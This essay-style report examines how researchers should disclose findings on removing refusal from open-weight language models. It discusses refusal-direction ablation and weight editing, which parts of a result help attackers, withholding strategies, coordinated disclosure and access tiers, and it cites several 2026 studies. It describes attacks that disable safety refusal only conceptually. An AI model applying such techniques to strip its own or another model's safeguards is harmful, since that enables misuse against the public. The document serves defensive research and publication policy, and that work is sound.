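Some defensive and diagnostic studies use the procedure directly. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) removes refusal as a stress test of safety pretraining, which tries to make a model safe through the data it learns from at the start instead of relying only on later training to refuse. The study compares original and edited versions across 20 systems to find out which parts of safety pretraining survive the edit at successive stages of a model's training. Each system gets 100 prompts, some harmful and some harmless.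 Several AI judges classify each answer as a refusal or not, and people label a small subset to check the judges. The researchers could not have run this test knowing only that a refusal direction exists, because they also needed a working way to remove it.

In a smaller example, the published code helped a critic find a possible flaw in the experiment. *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms*, a forum post from early 2026, begins by repeating the experiment on one of the original models, which has 1.8 billion parameters. The notebook made this "fairly straightforward". While working through it, the writer noticed that the harmful prompts were typically paired with harmless ones on unrelated subjects. This is a fair concern, because a direction found that way might partly reflect the subject of a request. A summary of the finding would probably not have revealed the problem. But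 the notebook would also have helped a beginner remove refusal from a model.

The table lists these two studies alongside the defences and tests described earlier. It separates the central claim, that one direction largely controls refusal, from the procedure for finding and changing that direction.

| Later work | How it uses the finding | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* | Repeats the removal on four models | Procedure for finding and removing the direction |
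| DeepRefusal | Removes refusal directions during training | The same procedure |
| Decoy defence | Plants a false signal for attackers to find | Knowledge of how attackers search |
| Detector combined with steering | Strengthens refusal during an attack | Procedure for finding the direction, but not for removing it |
| *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* | Compares original and edited versions across 20 systems | A working way to remove refusal |
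| *single direction vs low rank refusal in small llms* | Repeats the original experiment on one small model | The procedure, and in practice the notebook |

Most of this research needed more than the central claim, but if the team had published only the claim, other skilled teams could probably have worked out a suitable procedure themselves. According to the forum post, researchers already commonly looked for concepts by comparing a model's activations on contrasting sets of text. Publishing the procedure in full saved such teams time and gave them a common method to test their defences against. Skilled attackers could have worked it out too, so the full account probably made more difference to people with less expertise, whether they wanted to study refusal or remove it.

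The central claim alone would have been enough to produce the policy benefit the team hoped for, because a company deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know that people can easily remove refusal but doesn't need instructions for doing so. Nanda thinks the paper probably made people more aware of how fragile these safeguards are, though he doesn't know whether this led to any change. Companies have continued to release open-weight models. They may have considered the risk and accepted it, or the paper may not have influenced them.

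Researchers have at least produced new defences, which brings the hope for sturdier training closer to reality. The benefit of publication to research is well documented, but there is much less evidence that publication has made the models people use harder to alter.

### What a download count leaves out

The 5,000 models show that Nanda misjudged demand, but they aren't evidence that the paper caused serious harm. People want models without refusals for many reasons, and nobody can tell from a download whether someone is writing violent fiction, studying safety or planning a fraud. One commenter under the forum post described much of what companies train models to refuse as corporate censorship. Nanda agreed that many of these refusals were silly, but he thought refusals mattered for preventing serious misuse.

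Harm may also be concentrated among a few users. One download by a person with a dangerous plan and the means to carry it out could do more damage than a hundred thousand by curious hobbyists. That person is also the most likely to have retrained a model if the easier method had not existed. Download counts are therefore least informative about the users who matter most. Filling that gap would require evidence from actual crimes or attacks, including whether the offender used an altered model, how they altered it, and whether the model's help made any difference.

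Even good evidence of harm would not show how much of it the paper caused, because no one can observe what would have happened if Arditi's team had kept the method private. Researchers could partly address this by measuring how soon altered copies of new open models appeared before and after April 2024, and what share of those copies came from retraining. A sudden change would suggest that the method mattered. But the number of open models and the number of people using them may have grown over the same period, which would make altered copies more common regardless of what anyone published.

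The forecast in the ethics statement is therefore hard to score. High demand contradicts Nanda's reason for expecting little effect, but is compatible with the paper's conclusion that the overall risk did not change substantially. The paper set no level of uptake or misuse that would have proved this conclusion wrong. Others have a better chance of learning from a team's decision if the team names such a level before publishing and says when it will check.

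The low risk Nanda saw in 2024 depended partly on the limits of the models available then. When the preview came out, he did not think any existing model could help terrorists make better biological weapons, though he expected such models eventually. Both the method and the alternative of retraining models remain public as models improve. In the forum post, the team said it was not certain that a single direction would still control refusal in future models. In 2026, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* found that one still did in the four models it tested.

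## Choosing which details to leave out

The 2024 refusal paper published its finding in full, but a team with a similar finding could withhold part of it. This achieves nothing if readers can easily work out the missing part from the rest.

### The parts of a result

The central claim of a paper about refusal might be that one direction largely controls refusal in a certain model. Effect sizes support the claim by showing, for example, how far refusals fell when the team removed the direction. Controls, which are comparison experiments that rule out other explanations, also support it. A common control is to remove a random direction instead, to check whether any damage would make the model stop refusing.

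The paper also explains a general method for finding the mechanism. Applied to one model, the method gives layer coordinates and a fitted direction, which is the list of numbers that specifies the pattern in that model. The team needs prompts to fit the direction and test the result, and code to run the experiments. The team may also produce altered weights, a copy of the model that no longer refuses.

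The table rates these nine parts for a finding about an open-weight model. The ratings are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Part | Use to a defender | Gain to an attacker | How easily a reader can recompute it from the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central claim | Shows whether the safeguard is reliable | Usually small | Very easily, since almost any other part reveals it |
| Effect sizes | Show how urgent a repair is | Small; help in choosing between attacks | Easily, with the altered weights and a public test set |
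| Controls | Show that the explanation is right | Very small | With moderate work, by repeating the experiment |
| General method | Lets defenders examine other models | Large for skilled attackers, on future models too | With difficulty, unless the code is public |
| Layer coordinates | Show where to monitor or reinforce this model | Moderate; save a search on one model | Easily, from the method and the original weights |
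| Fitted directions | Let defenders build and test a monitor | Large, but for one model only | Easily, from the method, prompts and original weights |
| Prompts | Let others repeat the search and the tests | Small if similar prompts are public | Often easily, from public test sets |
| Code | Saves work and settles ambiguities in the text | Large, especially for less skilled attackers | With engineering effort, from a full description |
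| Altered weights | Give defenders a fixed model to test against | Largest for unskilled attackers, who need only download them | Easily from the code, with effort from the text |

Experimental controls are probably the safest part to publish in full, and defenders need them. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, studied what else changes in a model when researchers remove refusal so that it will help with legitimate security work. In a pilot on four small models, removing a random direction sometimes had the same effect as removing the supposed refusal direction. A defender who trusted such a refusal direction might monitor the wrong thing.

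A direction can also pass this test and still mislead. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) point out in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* that manipulating a direction may change a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to produce the behaviour. They warn that confusing these two kinds of direction could make monitoring unreliable. The difference matters much less to an attacker, who can use any direction that stops the model refusing.

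The rating for prompts is the least certain. Isaac and Gervais cite earlier work in which the choice of comparison prompts could determine whether a search produced a working direction. It may be worth withholding a set that took weeks of trial and error to assemble, but not a random sample from a public test set, because readers can draw their own.

The last column matters most for an open-weight model because everyone already has the original weights. A reader who also has the method and some suitable prompts can compute the coordinates, then the direction, then an altered copy of the model. Code automates these steps, so a team that publishes its code withholds nothing by leaving the coordinates out of the paper. Publishing the altered weights also reveals a good deal, since a reader can compare them with the originals to see what changed. A team therefore has to consider how much work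 its published materials, taken together, leave for someone who wants to disable the safeguard.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a team studies an open-weight model that refuses 95% of the harmful requests in a public test set. The well-known way of removing refusal lowers this only to 85%, so companies that use the model believe it is unusually robust. The team discovers that a second mechanism takes over when the first fails. Removing both mechanisms lowers refusals to 10%, while removing random patterns of the same size leaves them at 95%.

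The team can choose how precisely to state its central claim. Saying only that the model's resistance to refusal removal is unreliable would be enough to warn the companies. Saying that a second mechanism takes over would help defenders more, because they would learn that a monitor on the first mechanism is inadequate. But attackers would also learn why their attempts have failed. The central claim therefore reveals more than usual in this case, though an attacker who read only that sentence would still have to find the second mechanism.

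Deciding whether to publish effect sizes and controls is easier. The fall from 95% to 10% shows the developer that the problem is serious, but doesn't help anyone disable a safeguard. The prompts come from public test sets, so withholding them would do little except inconvenience honest readers.

The hardest decision is whether to publish the general method. Developers of other models could use it to look for backup mechanisms in their own models, and outsiders could use it to check the result, but attackers could use it to compute everything specific to this model. To judge how much each omission would help, the team might estimate how long two kinds of reader would need to produce an altered copy of the model.

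| What the team publishes | Experienced engineer | Hobbyist who can follow instructions |
|---|---|---|
| All nine parts | Minutes | Minutes |
| Everything except the altered weights | 1 hour | One evening |
| The same, without code or fitted directions | 4 days | Out of reach |
| The same, without layer coordinates either | 5 days | Out of reach |
| Only the claim, effect sizes, controls and prompts | 6 weeks | Out of reach |

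Withholding the layer coordinates delays the engineer by only one day, because the engineer already knows how to search for them, even though they seem like the most sensitive detail because they show where refusal is. Withholding the method delays the engineer by more than five weeks. For the hobbyist, only withholding the code together with the fitted directions makes a real difference.

The hobbyist's column is also less reassuring than it looks, because an engineer who needs five days to produce an altered copy can then post it for everyone, including hobbyists.

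A sensible release might include the claim, effect sizes, controls, prompts and an outline of how the search works, but not enough detail to repeat the search directly. The team would withhold the code, coordinates, fitted directions and altered weights, though it could share them privately with the model's developer. Withholding them would make the result harder for outsiders to check.

The answer would be different if the well-known method had already lowered refusals to 10%. Altered copies of the model would probably be circulating, and the team's code would give attackers little extra help. The team might still withhold its altered copy, since posting another one would help few defenders, but it would have much less reason to hide how the experiment worked.

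### What three teams withheld in 2026

Three papers from 2026 studied ways to remove refusal from open-weight models and explained what their teams would release. The teams made nearly opposite choices about releasing code and altered models.

*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) applied the 2024 method to a model with 320 billion parameters. Isaac and Gervais published their test harness, the software that runs and scores the experiments. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer models to see whether refusal had become harder to remove. Abliteration is a popular name for editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing.

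| Detail | Shi and colleagues, September | Isaac and Gervais, May | Young, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered models | Already public | Withheld or controlled | 36 open, 5 behind automatic approval, 5 withheld |
| Code | Withheld | Test harness and scoring code public | Public |
| Prompts | Those used to fit the directions withheld | Sanitised prompts public, enabling prompts withheld | Test prompts from public sets |
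| Answers to harmful requests | Not mentioned | Withheld | Withheld; refusal labels public |

Shi and colleagues withhold both the code and the fitted directions. They withhold the code mainly because it would work on any model of the same general design, so in their view it helps an attacker more than the altered weights of a single model would. Withholding the code makes sense if the worry is a skilled attacker who wants to alter the next large model, but it doesn't protect the model in the study, because people who want a version without refusals can download one. The case for withholding the fitted directions is weaker still, since most people would want them only to produce the same altered model.

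The account that published the altered model is named after the research programme behind the paper, so the authors' own organisation seems to have released it. This weakens the argument that the model was "already public", which normally means that an author has no control over what attackers have. If an organisation posts an altered model and later publishes a paper about it, outsiders can reasonably judge both as a single release. Otherwise any team could make a paper look less risky by releasing its most dangerous part first.

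The authors write that the paper is "not cost-neutral for an attacker" because it includes engineering details that make the attack easier to reproduce, though they don't reduce the computing or data it needs. They think the balance still favours defenders, who need the same details to check the right parts of a model. A common shortcut for listing those parts covers only 0.7% of them without producing an error, so a defence or an attack built with it would miss nearly all of them.

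That symmetry is a good reason to warn defenders, but it also means the shortcut had been protecting the model by accident. Attackers who know why their edits fail can fix them. The paper therefore raises the same problem as the invented example, because explaining the failure helps both attackers and defenders.

Shi and colleagues publish the categories of request that the model still partly refused after every edit they tried. They argue that this list tells defenders which refusals are hardest to remove and doesn't help attackers remove them. The second claim seems right for the edits they tested. But the list also reveals, by omission, the categories where at least one edit removed refusal completely, and an attacker could use that to judge whether an altered model would be worth the effort for a particular purpose.

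Isaac and Gervais withhold or control the altered models and their adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour when loaded with it. They also checked that their public data contained no answers in which a model complied with a request outside the permitted security tasks. For high-risk tests, they recommend changes that last only while the model is running, so that there is no altered model that could leak.

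The protection gained by withholding the adapters is less clear. It stops people from downloading them, but a reader with modest equipment could probably train something close, because the original models are small and public and the supplementary package is meant to include the source code and sanitised training data. That may be acceptable here, because adapters trained only on the permitted security tasks barely increased compliance with requests outside those tasks, from 10% to 13% on average.

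Young released the code, settings and logs, plus most of the 46 altered models. One reason for releasing the models was that others cannot rebuild them exactly from the settings alone. When Young's pipeline rebuilt four of them on different hardware from the original search, each model's number of refusals on 100 test prompts changed by five to nine. On the same hardware, the difference was at most two. Releasing the models also lets developers test defences against fixed copies.

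The other reason was that comparable models were already available. Young found public versions without refusals for nine of the ten original models, and evaluated such versions for five of those. He claims only that comparable models existed, not that they worked equally well, which matters because a more effective version could still add risk.

Access to Young's five altered versions of the tenth model requires approval, but the approval is automatic. Anyone with an account on the hosting site can get them, and the site passes on the person's contact details. Young acknowledges that this records access without limiting it. But he had found no public altered version of this model, so the argument from availability fails for it, and it had the strongest case for an effective restriction.

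The five models that Young did withhold come from Google's Gemma family, whose use policy forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". He could not say that the policy allowed him to share them. But other people had already posted altered versions of the same original model, so withholding these five probably protects very little. Young's strictest restriction was based on the licence rather than the level of risk. A team that wants to reduce misuse has to judge the risk separately, even if its lawyers have already told it what it may release.

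Both Isaac and Gervais and Young withheld the models' answers to harmful requests. These answers can contain the harmful content that refusal is meant to prevent, and they are not part of the interpretability finding. Leaving them out is a comparatively easy decision because most readers need only the scores and labels.

### Reasons for leaving out little

Other teams that studied refusal in 2026 published almost everything and gave brief reasons. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which parts of three open-weight models matter when researchers steer refusal up or down. Their paper includes layer coordinates and links to a public code repository. They accept that the work might help people bypass refusal but expect the benefits to be greater. They argue that people can already bypass refusal with carefully written prompts, whereas steering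 it requires access to a model's weights.

Although the point about access is a good one for hosted models, it is weak for the three open-weight models in the study, where requiring access excludes only people without a suitable computer or the skill to use the result.

Whether an easier attack exists depends on what the attacker wants. Copying a prompt that someone else has posted takes no skill, and it may be enough for a person with a single harmful request. But Shi and colleagues note that prompts leave refusal in place, so the attacker has to get past it again with every new request. An edit to the weights lasts, and whoever makes it can share the edited model. Shi and colleagues also rank this kind of edit as taking fewer resources than retraining. A team that says easier attacks exist should compare its method with the easiest way to get the same lasting result, not just the easiest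 way to get one harmful answer.

Cheng and colleagues could have defended their paper more strongly by arguing that its new contribution adds little to the attack. They found that they could discard between 85% and 96% of the numbers in a steering direction and keep most of its effect. This helps researchers understand how refusal works, but an attacker has little use for a shorter direction that works slightly less well than the full one. The same defence wouldn't apply to every paper on the subject.

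Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, reported a finding more useful to attackers. The researchers, from the AI company Nous Research, silenced a tiny share of the units inside each of eight chat models. Refusals fell by more than half in six of the models, and all eight kept writing fluently. On a scale where 1 means no repetition, all eight scored above 0.96 at full strength, while an older steering method left six below 0.60.

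Herring and colleagues believe that the scientific value of understanding these mechanisms outweighs the risk of attacks, and they plan to release their code. They may be right about the value, but much of it comes from learning that training seems to turn structures already present in a model into a control on refusal. Readers can learn this from the central claim and the control experiments. Scientific value is a reason to publish the paper, but not necessarily every part of the work. The code may also be worth releasing, but that requires a separate argument about how many defenders need it and how many attackers it would help.

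They add that similar findings are emerging elsewhere. If they mean papers that are already public, the point is relevant to how much attackers would gain. If they mean papers that other teams are about to publish, it is the argument that Shevlane and Dafoe exclude.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that directions like the ones they study can suppress safeguards. They say they steer against refusal only as a diagnostic test, not as a proposed safety measure. Their paper still gives layer coordinates and repeats the 2024 result on another open-weight model. Their purpose has no influence on what readers do with the experiment. A better defence would be that the 2024 method and the model were both public, so anyone able to use the coordinates could have computed them.

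These arguments are strongest for claims, controls and coordinates that readers could compute anyway. They are weaker for code that makes a new attack easy, and none is a reason to publish altered weights. Young's argument that defenders need fixed models to test against does at least apply directly to publishing those weights.

### How long an omission protects

Shi and colleagues say that their text contains everything someone needs to rebuild the withheld code, but they do not estimate how much engineering effort that would take. Once the code works, the edit takes about five minutes on eight data-centre processors. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the time the first capable person needs to write working code, and the protection ends if that person shares the code.

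The protection from leaving out a detail can run out quickly. Suppose there is a fixed chance each month that someone will rebuild the missing part and post it. The chance that the omission still protects after several months is the monthly chance of no rebuild, raised to the power of the number of months. The monthly chances below are invented.

| Chance of a public rebuild each month | Omission still protects after 6 months | After 12 months |
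|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 54% |
| 20% | 26% | 7% |

If the chance that someone rebuilds the missing part is 5% a month, the omission has an even chance of lasting a little over a year. At 20% a month, that falls to about three months. The actual chance depends on how popular the model is, how hard the missing part is to rebuild and whether attackers have a good alternative. The omission may not last as long if the paper attracts a lot of attention, because more people will try to rebuild what was left out.

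AI agents that write and run code could raise the monthly chance that someone rebuilds a withheld part. They could plausibly rebuild what Shi and colleagues withheld, which is programming that follows a detailed description. Withholding a key idea may protect a result better than withholding tedious work, at least while agents are better at programming than at original research. Before publication, a team could test an omission by giving an agent the draft and the original weights on a secure computer and measuring how long it takes to rebuild the missing part. Success would show that the omission offers little protection, but failure would be weaker evidence that it offers much, because a better agent might arrive within months and a human expert might already know how to rebuild the part.

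Rebuilding isn't always straightforward, even with a public tool. Another group had reported no refusals on 100 test prompts, but Young's two attempts to match that result with the same default settings left 59 and 63 refusals. Nobody had reviewed the group's report, so its figure may have been wrong, but small differences in hardware or random choices can also change the outcome. In a test on two small models, Young repeated ten runs with a different random starting point, and the share of harmful requests that the altered model still refused typically changed by about 9 percentage points.

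This kind of variation is a bigger problem for researchers who need to confirm a particular result than for attackers, who can keep trying until something works. A team shouldn't assume that a part is safe to publish just because honest readers have struggled to reproduce it exactly.

Even a short delay can help if the developer or the companies running the model use the time to prepare defences. By the time the attack arrives, the model may also be older and less useful than its competitors. A team that cannot name anything that would happen during the delay has little reason to expect much from it.

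Some details also stay useful to attackers longer than others. Limited evidence on similar models suggests that exact locations mostly change while the broad pattern stays. Herring and colleagues found this when they compared the original and instruction-trained versions of two models. Coordinates and fitted directions may therefore become much less useful when a developer retrains a model, but attackers can run a general method again. Young compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that removing refusal had not become uniformly harder in the newer ones. A published method may therefore help attackers with future models, so teams have more reason to be careful about releasing a method than the coordinates it produces for one model.

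## Sharing the withheld part with defenders, and when

A team that leaves its method and code out of a paper can still send them to people who could repair the model or protect its users. The team then has to decide who those people are, how much each needs to know, and how long they should have before it publishes the result.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

Security researchers have a routine for sharing withheld details with defenders, and *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* recommends it to people who study attacks on language models. For a finding about refusal, the routine would go roughly as follows.

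1. Work out who can act on the finding. For a hosted model this is the provider. For an open-weight model it may be the developer, the companies that run the model for customers, and the sites that distribute it.
2. Tell them privately, in as much detail as they need to do something about it.
3. Agree on a waiting period. The paper recommends making contact 60 to 90 days before publication.
4. Publish, with advice for anyone who is still exposed.
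5. State in the paper whom the team told and when.

The wait comes before publication because attackers act quickly afterwards. According to figures the same paper cites from the security company Rapid7, attackers were using more than half of the most widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure.

Language model researchers seem to skip the last step, and perhaps the others too. None of the 80 papers in the survey reported coordinating disclosure with anyone, though some researchers may have warned a company without mentioning it. Carlini and colleagues did better in a 2024 paper on stealing part of a hosted model. They wrote that they had reported the weakness to OpenAI, and they published only after the company had responded and reduced the risk.

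For open-weight models, *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* asks only for a best effort to notify the developer. Many companies have a channel for bug reports. If the developer is a small group, researchers can email the people who wrote the model's paper or open an issue on the site that hosts the model. Anyone can usually read such an issue, so a team should use it only to ask for a private contact and should leave the finding out.

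Sometimes there is no longer anyone in charge to notify. The survey borrows a thought experiment about a flaw in a medical implant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and an abandoned open model is in much the same position. In such cases, security researchers sometimes turn to a computer emergency response team, which handles security incidents, or to another trusted group.

Warning developers also takes more work when a study covers more models, because each warning is a personal conversation. A complete list of developers affected by the 2024 refusal method would have included a large part of the industry.

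### What the waiting period achieves

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions under which delaying public disclosure of a software flaw works. Attackers must not already know about the flaw. The vendor must be able to patch it before attackers find it on their own. Users must then install the patch before attackers can work out the flaw from it.

A hosted model can meet all three. Users have nothing to install, and outsiders can't inspect the changed weights. A filter is faster than a full repair, which the provider may not finish in 90 days because a weakness can be spread throughout the model and retraining can be too expensive. If the weakness remains when the paper appears, users need at least enough information to decide whether to accept the risk.

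An open-weight model fails the third condition, because an attacker has no reason to install the patch. Releasing a corrected version might even reveal the weakness, because attackers could compare the old and new weights, as they routinely do with patched software. This is probably harder when the developer has retrained the whole model, since nearly every weight will have changed slightly, but a narrow repair to one mechanism could stand out.

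The wait can still be useful to several groups, though they don't all need the same information.

| Recipient | What it can do during the wait | What it needs from the team |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the open model | Prepare sturdier refusal for the next model | The full method and results |
| Company running the model for customers | Add filters or monitoring, or switch models | How refusal fails and how to detect it |
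| Site that hosts open models | Prepare to find, label or remove altered copies | How to recognise an altered copy, but not how to make one |

Removing refusal from a private copy of a model doesn't affect the copy a company runs. The finding puts the company's customers at risk only if it also helps people write prompts that get past refusal, so a team warning the company should say whether it has any evidence of that.

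Protecting the next model is the strongest reason to wait, especially if the withheld part is a general method that would also work on it. But a developer may not release another model within 90 days. A team could extend the period only if the developer has a definite plan and a date.

A withheld part may well stay secret longer before the paper is published than after. Once the paper appears with a part missing, readers know that there is something to rebuild and roughly what it does. Before then, an attacker has to come up with the idea as well as build it.

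### A ladder with four levels

A team can treat different parts of what it withholds differently. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels. He wants researchers to be open about their evidence even when they can't disclose everything needed to repeat the work. He compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data but keep their manufacturing routes secret.

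The examples below apply the ladder to the invented team that found a second refusal mechanism behind the first.

| Level | What the ladder provides for | Example for the refusal finding |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, evaluation and overall results | The claim, effect sizes, controls and the code that scores refusals |
| L1, public with redactions | Public material with dangerous details removed and the reason recorded | An outline of the search that omits the layer coordinates and fitted directions |
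| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders under agreed terms | The search code and fitted directions, for the developer and an independent team |
| L3, delayed release | An announcement now and the material later | The general method, after the developer has had time to change how it trains refusal |

L2 limits who sees something and L3 limits when, so the levels don't form a strict order from open to closed, and a team can use both for the same file. For example, it could share its search code with the developer now and with everyone else next year. Different parts of one paper can also have different levels, as in the table.

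L1 is the easiest level to misuse, because a team can redact details that readers can recompute, such as coordinates. L2 requires real vetting, so Young's automatic approval of access requests does not qualify.

Navaie also sets conditions for a restricted paper to count as transparent. The team must list what it withheld, justify each restriction, describe any protective measures, explain how others can apply for access, and state what would make it reconsider. A sentence such as "we withhold our code for safety reasons" meets almost none of these conditions. A review committee approves the level of restriction, so the team doesn't decide alone.

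### A model of the head start

The ladder doesn't specify how long a delay should last. Landolt and colleagues study that question for a different kind of release, using a mathematical game to analyze when an AI company should release a new model that is good at both finding and exploiting software flaws.

The game's three players are a lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and chooses a window, the number of weekly rounds during which only the defender has the new model. With a window of zero, both sides get it at once. The lab can instead impose an embargo, which keeps the model from both for all 48 rounds of the game.

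The defender and the adversary then race over one or more software flaws. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The adversary only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work one out from the defender's patch. The probability that each attempt at a step succeeds depends on which AI model the player has. A working exploit does damage every week the adversary uses it, and the damage shrinks as users install the patch.

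If a step succeeds with probability p each week, it takes 1/p weeks on average. Adding these averages gives the expected time for each side's path. The table does this for a single flaw, using the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and the newer Claude Mythos Preview. It leaves out the route through the defender's patch.

| Who has the newer model | Defender ships a patch after | Adversary has an exploit after | Defender's lead |
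|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | −1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks | −3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks | +1.5 weeks |

The newer model speeds up both sides but helps the adversary more, partly because the adversary has fewer steps and partly because the model improved most at writing exploits. Giving it to everyone doubles the adversary's lead, while giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead. An embargo that withholds it from everyone leaves both sides where they were, so it gives the defender no head start.

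The cost of delay limits the window. The lab's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed cost for each week it keeps the model from the adversary:

Lab's payoff = defender's welfare − (weekly cost × weeks withheld)

In the main example, which involves two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit is the damage from one week of an exploit against users who have no patch. Each week of delay subtracts 0.05 units, or 1.2 over the full window, which leaves a net gain of 2.28. A longer window would protect the defender a little more, but the extra delay would outweigh the extra protection.

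The 168 days shouldn't be taken as advice. With one flaw instead of two, the best window halves to 84 days. Landolt and colleagues could not find public data on the cost of delay, so they tried a range of values and picked one. They got the success rates by asking one language model, GPT-5.1, to play five security experts and estimate them from test results. When they varied these estimates at random, some period of early access for the defender was still the best choice in 80% to 95% of cases. That supports giving the defender some early access, but every run assumed that the defender has more steps to get through.

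Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview, giving selected partners early access through a programme called Project Glasswing before any public release. Mozilla reportedly used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

### What carries over to research findings

The assumption of unequal paths applies well here. Someone who reads a full account of how to remove refusal can apply it to a downloaded model almost at once. A developer has to understand the finding, design a response, train and test a model, and persuade people to adopt it. Telling both at the same time therefore favours the attacker. The result about embargoes also applies, because a team that shares its finding with no one helps no defender, and an attacker may discover it anyway.

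The game's assumption about control is harder to accept. In the game, the lab decides exactly when the adversary gets the new model, because nobody else can build or copy it. A research team can't control a finding that way. Another group may find the same mechanism, particularly in an open model, or a recipient may leak it. Either would shorten the useful window by an amount the team can't know in advance.

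The game assumes that every user is protected nine weeks after the patch ships, so a head start can prevent damage for good. This assumption fails for open weights, because attackers may never patch their own copies. The formula would still show some benefit from a delay, because the game stops after 48 weeks and a late attack has less time to do damage, but in reality much of that damage would come later.

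The game also has a single defender who gets everything on the first day. Real defenders include independent researchers and small companies that a team has never heard of, and a private warning doesn't reach them. Landolt and colleagues leave differences between defenders to future work. The harms of delaying a research finding include the harm to these defenders and the time other scientists lose because they can't build on the result.

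### Public totals and restricted evidence

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of hazard, first as plain requests and then rewritten to get past refusal. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones. MLCommons had to decide what to release from a large set of working attacks.

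| Material | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each model's overall grade and its change under attack; results by hazard and by attack type for all models together | Each model's results by hazard and by attack type |
| Attacks | Broad categories | The specific attacks, the rewritten requests and the code |
| Scoring | The rubric, rules and measured error rates | The AI models that act as judges, their instructions and thresholds |

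MLCommons keeps the full record and lets authorised auditors and researchers see it under controlled conditions. Before publishing, it sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and to outside experts. It treated every decision as irreversible and judged each part by the worst harm that could realistically follow.

It restricted access to prevent misuse, but also to stop developers from training their models on the test requests to earn better grades. Publishing a refusal direction carries a similar risk, since a developer could make that one direction useless to attackers without blocking other ways of removing refusal.

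Accuracy was another reason. A member organisation proposed that MLCommons publish a named model's results for a sensitive hazard only with a margin of error. The consortium agreed but couldn't calculate an adequate one, because its automated judges still made too many mistakes and 24 requests per hazard is a small sample. It withheld these results for all 11 hazards and plans to publish many of them in later versions. The same caution makes sense for a claim that a particular model's refusal is easy to remove. Companies may abandon a sound model because of a mistaken claim, and even a correct claim shows attackers which model to download.

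Severity alone doesn't determine how much the consortium publishes, even for two of the worst hazards. For weapons that can kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than totals across all models. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each model, because child-safety experts said these would be valuable to organisations responding to such abuse. The reason for the difference seems to be that people outside the AI companies can use the child-exploitation results to protect others.

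### Two precedents from biology

Biologists have used both kinds of restriction described in the ladder's upper levels. In 2013, scientists at a public health laboratory reported what they believed was a new form of botulinum toxin, which they had been unable to neutralise. They published two papers in *The Journal of Infectious Diseases* without the genetic sequence needed to make the toxin. The journal normally required authors to disclose sequences, but its editors agreed to wait until new treatments existed.

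This release was to be delayed until a defence was available. But when other laboratories received the strain, they found that a standard antitoxin worked against the toxin, so the scientists had been waiting for a treatment that already existed. Lewis and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper on information hazards in biotechnology that the restriction had also reduced the number of groups able to work on countermeasures. A mistaken claim about refusal could go uncorrected in the same way if the only people allowed to examine it have no reason to doubt it.

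In the other case, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI in 2023 to write alternative genetic codes for the poison ricin (The Tech, 2025). They sent the codes to four companies that make DNA to order, and nearly all the codes passed the companies' safety screening. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

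Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers for ten months to develop patches for the screening software, and delayed publication until the patches were in wide use, according to Horvitz in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Their paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, appeared in *Science* about two years after the project began. The study had produced more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and even the updated software missed a small fraction of them, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

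The researchers also restricted part of the data and code after publication. They sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it was and gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit. Applicants for access must give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and those approved sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. *Science* accepted the arrangement. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

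Nobody could recall the open-source protein design software, just as nobody can recall an open-weight model, so attackers could still use it. The defence worked at DNA synthesis instead. *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's summary of the study, describes this step as a choke point because someone who designs a protein on a computer still needs the DNA to make it. Updating the screening at that step could protect against designs from any copy of the software.

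A team with a finding about refusal can look for a step where defenders could block misuse of an altered model. If the worst misuse would be helping someone make a toxin, companies that synthesize DNA are among the defenders, and they may need a warning more than the model's developer does. Fraud and harassment have no step that is as easy to block, because the attacker needs little beyond the text the model writes.

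### Outsiders, leaks and delays that never end

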